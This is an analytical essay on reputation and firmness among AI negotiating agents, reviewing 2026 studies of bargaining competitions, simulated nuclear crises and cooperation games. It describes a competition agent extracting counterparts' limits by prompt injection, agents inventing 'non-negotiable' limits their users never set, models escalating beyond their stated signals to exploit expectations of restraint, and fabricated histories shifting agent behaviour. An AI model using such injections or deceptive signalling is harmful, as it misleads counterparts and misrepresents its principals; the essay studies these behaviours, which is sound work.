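Firmness can still earn a negotiator more if the other side gives way first. Suppose a seller who splits the difference sells the chair for $80 and gains $40. Insisting on $100 would raise the gain to $60 per sale, so the seller would earn more overall if it kept more than two thirds of the deals it would otherwise have made. Agents reached a deal in 68% of chair negotiations on average. A seller with that rate would earn more by insisting on $100 unless its rate fell below about 45%. With a reputation at stake, it could lose even more deals and still benefit, because some of the failed negotiations would make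 later buyers more willing to pay its price.

The refusals cost the two sides together an average of roughly $25 per negotiation. Every pair had $80 to gain from a sale, but about a third of them made no deal.

The models themselves may not be the cause of this. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract between nine newer models, using standard instructions in place of competing entrants' tactics. The buyer knew how strong demand was and the seller did not. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time, but they were slow, taking 2.98 rounds on average against a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. If delay reduces a deal's value, as it does for the two rug hagglers, the extra rounds used up between 21% and 34% of the value that the best possible deal would have created.

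Liang and Xu also varied how patient the agents were. The instructions gave each side's patience as a number that both agents could see, and these numbers explained 90% of the variation that their design produced in the split. A principal that could wait only a week might therefore gain by telling its agent to bargain as if it could wait a month, although the best setting depended on the model and on which side it represented. But the agents received these numbers as facts, whereas the glove supplier would hear about the hospital group's patience only from the hospital group's own agent, which has good reason to exaggerate it.

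The buyer's share also depended on the model. When two copies of the same model bargained with each other, buyers got 40% of the value on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. For GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% when the agents could send only numbers, so the buyers' own words had apparently been getting them worse terms.

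A rejected offer does less harm when there are other chances to trade. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in bargaining games with more than two players. The statistical agents made aggressive offers that the others often rejected, and they still earned the most. The language models were more cautious and earned about as much as the people did.

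The other side's alternatives matter for the same reason. In the chair negotiations, both sides had other options. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since it may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. A glove supplier with a full warehouse and no other customer might give in to a hard demand from a buyer it had never met, and an observer who saw only the price could mistake the supplier's desperation for the buyer's resolve.

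### Telling a real limit from a stated one

The competition was a poor test of whether agents can recognise a genuine limit, because every seller had the same $40 alternative and every buyer the same $120 one. Some agents set stricter limits of their own. The overall winner, "NegoMate", wrote itself a plan before each negotiation, and one plan was to sell the chair for no less than $100. It refused $90 and sold for exactly $100 to a buyer who had no way of knowing that the limit existed.

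The agent "Inject+Voss" uncovered such limits crudely, with a prompt injection, a message written so that an AI model treats it as an instruction. It asked its counterparts to list their first, second and best final offers, and assured them that it could not see the answers. One buyer replied that it would pay $100, then $110 and finally $120. Inject+Voss accepted the $120 at once, which left the buyer no better off than if it had gone to the store. Inject+Voss came second in the competition for value claimed, though counterparts gave it some of the lowest ratings.

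When a counterpart didn't answer, Inject+Voss was instructed to complain about every offer and to accept one only after the counterpart had made it five times in a row. This tests firmness, but any agent that knows the rule can pass easily, since repeating a number takes almost no effort when there is no penalty for delay.

Some agents even accept deals worse than their alternatives. A buyer facing Therapist 2.0 paid $126 for the chair and a small cushion when a similar chair was on sale for $120. The iPhone agent that Stanford HAI described made a larger mistake of this kind, overspending by $400. In Liang and Xu's tests, 19.2% of negotiations among the weakest models ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with none among the strongest. Some of the competition's results may therefore reflect the limitations of GPT-4o-mini.

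Agents also claim limits that their users never set. Pan and colleagues found that agents presented a user's flexible preference as an absolute limit in 2.92% of negotiations when working alone and in 17.35% when they had a user to consult. One user told its agent that a figure was a target, with room to go lower, and warned it not to make up a tougher limit. The agent still told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

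If agents commonly claim false limits, honest limits will be less believable. Suppose 10% of glove buyers can't pay more than $4.40, and their agents always call that price non-negotiable. The other 90% would prefer to pay $4.40 but will pay $5.00 if they must. If 2.92% of these buyers' agents also call $4.40 non-negotiable, a supplier who hears the claim should think it 79% likely to be true. If 17.35% of them do, the likelihood drops to 39%.

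Given the profits used earlier, a supplier that expects only one sale should hold out for $5.00 whenever the buyer is more likely than not to give in. It would accept $4.40 in the first case and refuse it in the second. In the second case, buyers with a real limit would get no gloves because other people's agents had exaggerated.

In Pan and colleagues' negotiations, overstating a limit correlated only weakly with an agent's payout (0.08), while making an extreme opening offer correlated more strongly (0.39). Counterparts may have discounted the overstated limits, or the agents may have given way after stating them. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't show that extreme offers caused the higher payouts.

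In a one-off deal, an agent that calls $4.40 its final price and then pays $4.70 loses nothing afterwards. A supplier that kept the messages would know in the next deal that this buyer had gone above its stated final price.

### If the same agents met again

Vaccaro and colleagues list repeated negotiations as the first gap in their work. They suggest that warmth might help more once agents can refer to past encounters, or that agents might do best by switching between warmth and dominance from one negotiation to the next.

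Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose experiments in which researchers set an agent's warmth and dominance directly, which would avoid using prompts that differ in many ways at once. They consider it an advantage that an AI agent can face a hostile counterpart and begin the next negotiation unaffected. This is a useful control in an experiment on personality, but it also prevents a reputation from forming. To study reputation, researchers would have to let the next counterpart see what happened, as some experiments do by giving agents past records.

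They leave open whether dominance brings early gains that shrink as counterparts grow resentful or stop engaging. Research on people gives a partial answer. Negotiators who came away from one negotiation with a better opinion of it tended to get better economic results in the next, although pride in the first result could also hurt them. A reputation for resolve works differently from goodwill, because it can help a negotiator even when the other side resents it. The glove supplier may dislike the hospital group after last week's walkout and still decide that $4.40 is better than another lost sale.

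## Simulated nuclear crises: AI leaders who remember each other

The agents in the MIT competition had no record of one another, but those in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) did. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had AI models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis and showed each model how the other had behaved so far. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

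### Signals, actions and a short memory

Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options. These ranged from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and nuclear threats to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne numbered them from -95 to 1,000 but gave the models only verbal descriptions. The side that chose the more forceful option generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game.

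Each model also issued a signal, a public statement of its next action, but didn't have to follow it. The opponent saw the signal only on the following turn, together with the action. A false signal therefore couldn't mislead the opponent about the current move and could only affect its later predictions.

The models' memory was a panel that listed the opponent's signals and actions over the last five turns and marked whether they matched. Major betrayals, which were nuclear-level actions that went far beyond the signal, stayed on a separate list for longer. Each lost about 15% of its weight per turn, which would leave about a fifth after ten turns. Payne modelled this on research suggesting that people remember intense moments best. Elsewhere, the paper says that both sides saw the complete history.

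The panel was better suited to judging honesty than resolve. If a model threatened a nuclear strike, the panel dropped that evidence of its resolve after five turns, whether or not the model followed through. If a model announced restraint and then struck, the betrayal stayed on the list.

The software kept the record until the game ended. Within a game, each model faced the same opponent throughout and could benefit later from what it had done earlier. This design therefore met three of the four conditions for a reputation, and the only doubt was whether past conduct predicted future conduct.

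### How far actions matched words

Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points. He also had every model give its opponent two credibility ratings each turn, one for matching actions to signals and one for following through on threats and aims, which he called resolve.

| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
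| Action was more forceful | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action was less forceful | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Opponent rated its signals highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Opponent rated its resolve highly credible | 46% | 51% | 26% |

Claude was much more likely to do what it had signaled at low levels of escalation than at higher ones. Below 200 points, a range that covers conventional war and the mildest nuclear gestures, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500 points, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced, and above 500 points 60% did. In one game it announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) but instead threatened to destroy the opponent's major cities (850).

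Part of this divide may come from how mismatches are counted. Neighbouring conventional options are at most 10 points apart, so a model could announce limited sanctions (20), order artillery exchanges (60) and still count as truthful. Between 175 and 950, neighbouring options are at least 75 points apart, so a difference of one step counts as a mismatch. Sorting the turns by the action taken has a similar effect, because the most forceful actions are the most likely to exceed what the model announced.

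The resolve ratings didn't measure firmness either. In games without a deadline, opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve highly credible 43% of the time and Claude's 46%. Yet GPT-5.2 lost all four of those games against other models, and Claude won all six of its own. Opponents trusted GPT-5.2 to follow through on its stated intentions, which were usually to hold back.

### Building trust and spending it

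In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for general readers, Payne (2026) wrote that the models "actively cultivate reputations, then exploit them". The evidence is stronger for exploiting than for cultivating. Before one nuclear escalation, Claude reasoned that its opponent probably expected more restraint "based on my previous responses", and that a sudden jump would exploit this mistake. Claude was clearly using an expectation that already existed. To show that it had held back earlier to create that expectation, we would need evidence of a plan in the earlier turns, or a comparison with games in which opponents couldn't see the record, which Payne didn't run.

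Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". But Payne's briefing had already described one of the two leaders as known for unpredictable behaviour. A Claude instance playing that leader mentioned its "unpredictable reputation" on the first turn, before it had done anything.

The most dramatic case is GPT-5.2's game against Gemini, which had a 20-turn limit. GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint for 18 turns. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat (350) but only continued the conventional war (80). Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had done less than it threatened and predicted another conventional move. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 launched several tactical nuclear strikes, and the game ended in all-out nuclear war.

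Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation. Gemini was wrong about what GPT-5.2 would do, but GPT-5.2's final signal was 725 and it chose 725. The increase from there to 1,000 came from a rule that made nuclear-level actions more forceful than intended 5% to 15% of the time.

The models often predicted each other's actions well. Claude's forecasts of the opponent's next action missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But according to Payne, opponents failed to adapt to Claude's habit of going beyond its nuclear signals, even though it was visible in the panel. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's jumps to poor self-knowledge.

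The accident rule also distorted the record by changing 46 moves across 18 of the games. Only the side that had the accident was notified, and no model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, so a model could gain a reputation for aggression from an action it hadn't chosen.

### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no limit except a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. Leaving out the games between copies, the results were:

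| | Won–lost without a deadline | Won–lost with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline but lost all three that had one. In one of the losses, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had failed to follow through on an earlier nuclear threat, which Claude took as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening, so it expected no more than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won outright. Across all deadline games, GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 points to 200, and opponents rated its resolve highly credible 67% of the time.

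As the last move approaches, a reputation loses its value, so the incumbent in the chain-store game stops fighting. But in Payne's game, a forceful last move could win everything and left the opponent no turn to retaliate. GPT-5.2 gave up its restraint at the end; in another game, it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover".

The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. One included a warning of an imminent nuclear attack, and in another, defeat would destroy the regime. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario. But he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the nuclear-attack scenario, when no deadline was enforced, which suggests that time pressure mattered.

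### Threats, credibility and concessions

Opponents reduced their level of force on the next turn after 29% of Claude's 34 conditional threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's 241. Claude's lead should have been larger if a reputation for following through makes threats work. Payne doesn't say how often opponents reduced force when nobody had threatened them, so the threats may have had no effect. De-escalation followed tactical nuclear use in only 4 of 28 cases. Payne says deterrence worked mainly for models that had already shown they would act, but four cases are weak evidence for this.

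Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of preventing it. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side found the other credible, the conflict turned nuclear on turn 4, and one side won on turn 7. He calls this a "credibility trap", in which each side believes the other's threats and escalates instead of backing down.

The other two games between copies don't fit this pattern. GPT-5.2 and its copy also found each other credible, but in 40 turns they never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The two copies of Gemini had little trust in each other and reached the nuclear level on the first turn. Each model played its copy only once, and the models' habits explain the results at least as well as credibility does.

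Losing models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or withdrawal, even a symbolic one. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that training may discourage surrender, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

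The models had good reasons not to concede. Under the rules, territory generally went to the side that used more force, and a peaceful settlement earned no reward. The scenario texts also included warnings that weakness would be punished. In one, three allies had said that backing down would make them reconsider their security commitments. Scholars still disagree about how far weakness is punished among real states, but the scenarios presented it as fact.

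### Objections to the study

Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested, as they since have. The memory is another limitation, because a designer chose what it kept and for how long. A ten-turn panel, or a list of broken threats instead of betrayals, might have produced different reputations. Every turn also began with a prompt to judge credibility, so the models' frequent discussion of it isn't strong evidence that they would discuss it unasked.

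Most published criticism concerns the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, praise the design but argue that such games provide evidence about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They suspect the models learned to escalate from their training texts. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about ending a war on poor terms, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. If Panda and Reddie are right, the models may have learned an exaggerated idea of resolve.

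League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point to the structure of the game instead. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed AI players, who set their own goals and could propose any move. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran the game only a few times, and it differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they don't claim to have found the cause. But their result makes it harder to treat the absence of concessions as a fixed trait of AI models.

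The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the accident rule could only escalate. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, and in two of them the rule had raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level. The post criticises Payne for counting those two games as evidence of how far GPT-5.2 was willing to go, although his paper also states that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war.

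Payne doesn't appear to have replied to these critics, but in his paper he anticipates the complaint that the Cold War setting steered the models. He answers that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently under the same briefings. This is a reasonable defence of the differences between the models, but it doesn't explain what they had in common, such as never conceding.

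### If every crisis starts afresh

Payne's models remembered their opponents only within a game, so his results also hint at what happens when the record disappears. In two separate games, Gemini noticed that GPT-5.2's threats had been empty so far, predicted a milder response than GPT-5.2 gave, and lost to a sudden nuclear escalation. The Gemini instance in one game couldn't learn from the other game, but a government that kept its own notes on both crises could have warned it.

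Such notes could also describe the model. Claude's most forceful action was 850 in 10 of its 14 games, and it never escalated to all-out nuclear war. An opponent that studied those games might conclude that Claude's final threat was empty. A new Claude instance would inherit this reputation without knowing it, and so would any other state that used the same model.

How much an opponent could learn this way depends on how consistent instances are. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, separate questions with no history attached. They asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, all five answers matched only 43% of the time, although shuffling the order of the options may explain some of the variation. Answers also varied with the state the model was advising,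 and seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or strikes most often for North Korea. One instance's firmness is therefore uncertain evidence of what the next will do, especially if the next works for a different principal.

A fresh instance may still act to protect a reputation. In the game between two Claudes, one justified a major nuclear escalation by saying that otherwise "every rival worldwide" would see that pressure could defeat its resolve. The game had no other rivals or later crises. Claude had read in the scenario that backing down would bring challenges around the world, and it repeated this as a reason to stand firm. The hospital group could similarly tell each new glove buyer that other suppliers will hear whether it gives in. Whether or not this is true, it might give an instance with no past or future of its own a reason to hold out.

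## Experiments that give AI agents a record of past dealings

A warning that other suppliers will hear about a concession is true only if they have some way to learn of it. In several experiments from 2026, researchers gave AI agents information about past dealings (lists of past moves, trust scores or gossip) and measured how the agents used it. Most of these experiments measured cooperation rather than firmness, but they are relevant because any reputation depends on whether those who read a record act on it.

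### Four ways to get selfish agents to cooperate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests six language models in four games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns nothing. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pot, which grows by half before everyone gets an equal share. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers name prices from $2 to $5, and the one with the lower price profits at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

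The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which was tested both with and without reasoning. They were told to maximise their own points. When they played a game only once, all except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in one of four ways. Under repetition, the same players kept meeting, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and could see their last three rounds. Under reputation, each player met new partners every round and could see what those partners had done in their last three rounds. A fuller version also covered the partners' earlier partners.

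Under mediation, players could let a mediator choose their moves by a published plan, such as cooperating if every player delegated and defecting otherwise. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on their moves, such as a fine for defecting. The models drafted the plans and contracts and voted on them.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

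| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Played once | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Reputation was about half as effective as repetition. In the traveler's dilemma it was no better than having no record, but in the trust game it recovered two thirds of the possible gain.

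The incentives don't explain this gap. With an 80% chance of another round, a game lasts five rounds on average, so a player in the prisoner's dilemma who always cooperates with cooperative partners can expect 10 points. A player who defects in the first round, and whose later partners all defect in return, can expect 3 points from that round and 4 from the rest, for a total of 7. The defector's total is the same whether the later partners are old or new, provided new partners read the record and respond to it. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four changes can make cooperation an equilibrium, although universal defection remains one too.

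The reputation games also gave players most of what a reputation needs: a visible record, a number that linked the record to them, and a stake in later rounds. But their partners often did not respond to the record in a way that made cooperation worthwhile.

### What a good record earned

Under reputation, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, so a good record brought no visible reward. Part of this difference may reflect a general decline in cooperation as the game went on, because partners without a history appeared only in the first round. The models punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round.

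The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Under reputation, 58% of their explanations discussed uncertainty about the other player's intentions, and none appealed to reciprocity. The models also cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when the game was likely to last longer. As the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, the share of the possible gain achieved under the simpler version of reputation fell from 54% to 32%. A reputation should be worth more when its owner can use it more often, so the models were probably not weighing its future value.

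The fuller record, which adds information about earlier partners, lowered cooperation in all four games, most of all in the trust game. This is discouraging for resolve, because a player who defects against a known cheat looks like a cheat to anyone who sees only the defection. In theory, information about earlier partners solves this problem by letting later players see that the defection was justified.

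A record of walkouts needs the same kind of context, such as the supplier's demand for $5.00. But a sentence about that demand would be easier to read than the nested histories in this experiment, and newer models may handle both better.

Mediators and contracts are attractive for agents that forget because they don't depend on anyone's memory, but the agents must still design and accept good terms. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating to a proposed mediator was an equilibrium 80% to 89% of the time, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. A binding contract also doesn't help an agent that gives too much away when it signs. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes "overly nice", averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected.

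They also simulated users repeatedly switching to whichever models earned the most. Cooperation rose to 99–100% under repetition, mediation and contracts. They could not run this simulation for reputation, because partners change under that mechanism and so fixed groups of models can't be compared.

### When a longer record hurts

Showing agents more of the past can make them less cooperative. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of the same model play versions of these four games with one another for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. They tested seven models with downloadable weights and varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. In the trust game, the models cooperated at these rates:

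| Past rounds visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3% | 83% | 93% | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 16% | 29% | 9% | 3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 100% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2% | 39% | 45% | 21% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1% | 0% | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 15% | 22% | 38% | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5% | 100% | 98% | 90% | 98% |

With no history, cooperation almost disappeared from the trust game and the public goods game. In the public goods game, six of the seven models cooperated at most 11% of the time, while Mistral-7B did so 66% of the time. The agents could not reward or punish past moves because they had forgotten them by the next round. The other two games were less affected. Depending on the model, cooperation ranged from 3% to 82% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 2% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

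Cooperation usually peaked when the players could see between one and five past rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, it then declined as the history grew. In the other ten, five of which were in the prisoner's dilemma, it stayed above 90% whenever the players could see at least two rounds.

Liu and colleagues suggest that one stray defection provokes retaliation, and that both then stay visible for up to 80 rounds and make the players pessimistic. To test whether the record's content or its length caused the drop in cooperation, they kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. The recovery was weaker when they left in more genuine rounds.

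So these agents could handle a long record but responded badly to its contents. The test also shows that a false history can change an agent's behaviour.

Explicit reasoning often made the problem worse. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in the trust game when it answered immediately, but only 7% of the time when it had to reason first. The kind of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a small amount of extra training on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in the public goods game. Its cooperation with 80 rounds visible then rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in all four games. Since 98% of the candidate examples ended in cooperation, the model may partly have learned just to cooperate, though it also cooperated in games where the moves had different labels.

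In another test, an agent that could see two past rounds played the trust game with one that could see 80. The agent with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points in the case of Llama-4-Scout. That isn't the same as resolve, because the agent was reacting to what it remembered of the other player, whereas a firm glove buyer refuses to pay more than $4.40 however the supplier behaved last month.

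Short histories worked best for cooperation in these experiments, but a record of resolve has to reach back to the last real confrontation. A designer could keep a brief note of that confrontation and drop most of the routine dealings since, but whoever writes the note would then decide what later negotiators believe.

### Finding the saboteur and still failing to agree

Some systems may record past dealings as a single number for each counterpart. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, using negotiations among five parties over projects such as permits for neighbourhood delivery hubs. Each project had five issues with four options apiece, giving 1,024 possible packages, and four of the five parties had to support a deal. One party wanted every negotiation to fail and disguised its obstruction as ordinary bargaining.

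The same five parties played 20 games of up to 15 rounds each. They forgot everything between games except a private trust score from 0 to 1 for each of the others. In one version they set the scores by their own criteria, and in another they followed a rubric of five measures. In a third, based on an older method called the beta reputation system, they counted good and bad conduct and a program calculated

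trust = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).

Here "good" and "bad" are running totals. Each game adds at most one unit of evidence, split between the two, and older evidence loses 10% of its weight per game. The score starts at 0.5, rises to 0.67 after one game with only good conduct, and always stays below 0.92.

Sarker and colleagues concentrated on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning, because the other models either agreed almost every time already or often accepted deals worse than no deal. By the fifth game, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and method. But these scores did not significantly raise the rate of agreement unless the agents also received advice on how to use them. Grok's results in games with one hard bargainer, using the beta reputation system where there were real scores, show this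 clearly:

| What the agents received | Games that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% |
| Scores without advice | 35.5% |
| Scores with advice | 68.5% |
| Advice, with the scores from the games without advice | 66.0% |
| Advice, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Advice, with random scores | 55.5% |

Scores and advice together raised agreement by 23 percentage points compared with no scores. The fourth row shows that the advice worked mainly by changing how agents used the scores, since it helped almost as much when agents had formed the scores without it. Advice with uninformative scores did not significantly raise agreement.

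The benefit varied by model. Gemini identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok when both used their own criteria. But Gemini's largest gain was 16 points, and it showed no significant gain when the group included two hard bargainers.

Every game contained at least seven packages that all four honest parties could have accepted. In about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and two hard bargainers, at least one such package came up for a vote and failed because an honest hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but it noticed in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was decisive because the saboteur was certain to reject. Cosentino and colleagues similarly found that agents that knew what the other side valued didn't bargain better as a result.

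### Did honest hard bargainers look like saboteurs?

The hard bargainers in this study come closer to a test of resolve than anything in the cooperation games. They were instructed to reject, by default, any package only slightly better than no deal, to ignore pressure, and to give way only on strong evidence that the others had nothing more to offer. Without trust scores, they rejected between 67% and 81% of the proposals that would have left them better off than no deal, and other parties could easily take such frequent rejection to mean that they wanted no agreement.

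Most agents could tell the saboteur from honest hard bargainers, but Gemini had trouble when it used the rubric. The rubric counted, among other things, how often a party's rejection sank a deal that one more vote would have saved, and how often it rejected a deal that most others accepted. Both measures treat an honest refusal the same as sabotage. Using the rubric, Gemini ranked an honest party below the saboteur in about 10% of comparisons. Sarker and colleagues also looked at votes on acceptable offers from parties the voter distrusted. When Gemini used the rubric, only 27% to 30% of these votes were on the saboteur's offers, and most were on offers from honest hard bargainers. In every other combination of the two models and three methods, at least 69% were on the saboteur's offers.

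The beta reputation system avoided most of this confusion by defining bad conduct better. Its instructions did not treat firmness, rejections or unmet demands as bad in themselves. A party earned a bad mark for inconsistency, for example by demanding an option, receiving it and then objecting to something else without explanation. Using this system in a group with two hard bargainers, both Gemini and Grok gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 89% of assessments. A supplier could apply the same distinction to the hospital group. It could treat the group as firm for holding at $4.40 every week, but mark it down for getting $4.40 and then demanding $4.20, which would show that $4.40 was never its real limit.

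But the system gave no credit for firmness either, such as repeating a demand, so the score was little help in predicting how long a party would hold out. *TradeWar*'s separate entries for trust and concession tendency would preserve that information.

When agents chose their own criteria, consistency and willingness to compromise together received about three quarters of the weight, so a firm party does well on the first and badly on the second. With advice, Grok's hard bargainers scored the saboteur higher than its more flexible agents did, at an average of 0.56 compared with 0.31. The hard bargainers often saw steady refusal as a sign of reliability, while the flexible agents saw it as unwillingness to cooperate. The same organisations always played the same roles, so differences between the organisations may explain part of this gap. The hard bargainers gave a saboteur credit for what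 looked like resolve, which is the reverse of Gemini's mistake.

The saboteur gained little from its stubbornness because the others could do without it. When the parties had trust scores and advice, they designed 41% to 52% of proposals to pass without a distrusted party's vote, compared with at most 13% when they had no scores. In the bargaining models, a party that never changes its position wins concessions because no deal is possible without it. Here, four votes out of five were enough, so the other parties could stop trying to satisfy the saboteur. An honest party with the same reputation might receive the same treatment. The hospital group's walkouts can work only on a supplier that would rather sell it gloves at $4.40 than lose its business.

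The study also suggests that a reputation for honesty can support firmness, because a trusted party's claim that it can't go further is more believable than a stranger's. The advice was that a tolerable deal backed by trusted parties was "likely near the best you can get", because those parties had not misrepresented their positions before. With this advice, Grok's hard bargainers rejected fewer of the deals that were better for them than no deal. Similarly, a supplier that had never seen the hospital group walk out might still believe that its price was final, if the group had never called a price final and then paid more.

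Sarker and colleagues measured how often the parties agreed and the honest parties' average gain. For Grok with one hard bargainer, that gain rose by 43% to 45% in the two best versions with advice. Neither measure shows whether a hard bargainer earned more by holding out, so the study doesn't establish what a reputation for resolve was worth to its owner.

### Gossip

Gossip needs only a participant who talks, not the recording system that scores and histories usually need. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied gossip in a donation game, where a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. Each player alternates between the two roles and never meets the same partner twice, so nobody can repay a gift directly.

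If only the two participants see what happens, selfish players never give. If recipients can tell the whole community, giving can continue as long as the game has no known end and

γ ≥ *c* / *b*,

where γ is the value now of a point in the next round. A donor pays *c* today to keep a good name and, as the recipient in the next round, collects a benefit worth γ*b* today. If a gift costs 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, γ has to be at least one third.

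Without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never gave, and GPT-4o mini gave 36% of the time. Zhu and colleagues then let agents gossip by posting public messages about what they had seen, in one of five tones that expressed approval or disapproval. Gossip consistently increased cooperation across eight models and several kinds of game. The agents identified persistent defectors and gradually stopped helping them. They also compared messages with their own experience, which limited the damage from false ones. A simple good-or-bad label could not fully replace the written messages.

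The models with stronger reasoning gave only when a good reputation would benefit them later, while chat models often gave regardless. In the reputation experiments in *CoopEval*, by contrast, even recent models made poor use of their partners' records. One possible reason for the difference is that a message can include a judgment about who deserves help, so readers don't have to work it out from a list of moves.

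Suveen Ellawela's 2026 study also concerns reputation among AI agents, who play repeated games of Avalon, in which loyal players look for hidden traitors. Sarker and colleagues class it with studies in which researchers observe trust as it emerges but don't give it to the agents as information to use.

Gossip might spread a reputation for resolve quite easily. A complaint about a cheat makes others less willing to help the cheat. But a glove supplier that complains that the hospital group walked out over 60 cents a box is telling other suppliers what the group wants them to know. Some might refuse to deal with the group, but those that still want its business would have reason to start at $4.40.

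### Retaliation or concession

These results are hard to apply to resolve, mainly because the best response to a player with a tough record is to fight back in some games and to back down in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects the other to defect earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it does best to defect too. In the chain store game, a rival who expects a price war does best to stay out of the market.

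The glove negotiation resembles the chain store, because a supplier that is sure the hospital group will walk out at $5.00 should accept $4.40. The evidence that agents respond to recorded defections by defecting therefore doesn't show how they would respond to recorded walkouts. A supplier's agent that works out its best response should concede, but one that copies the behaviour in the record might refuse to lower its price, and both sides would lose the deal.

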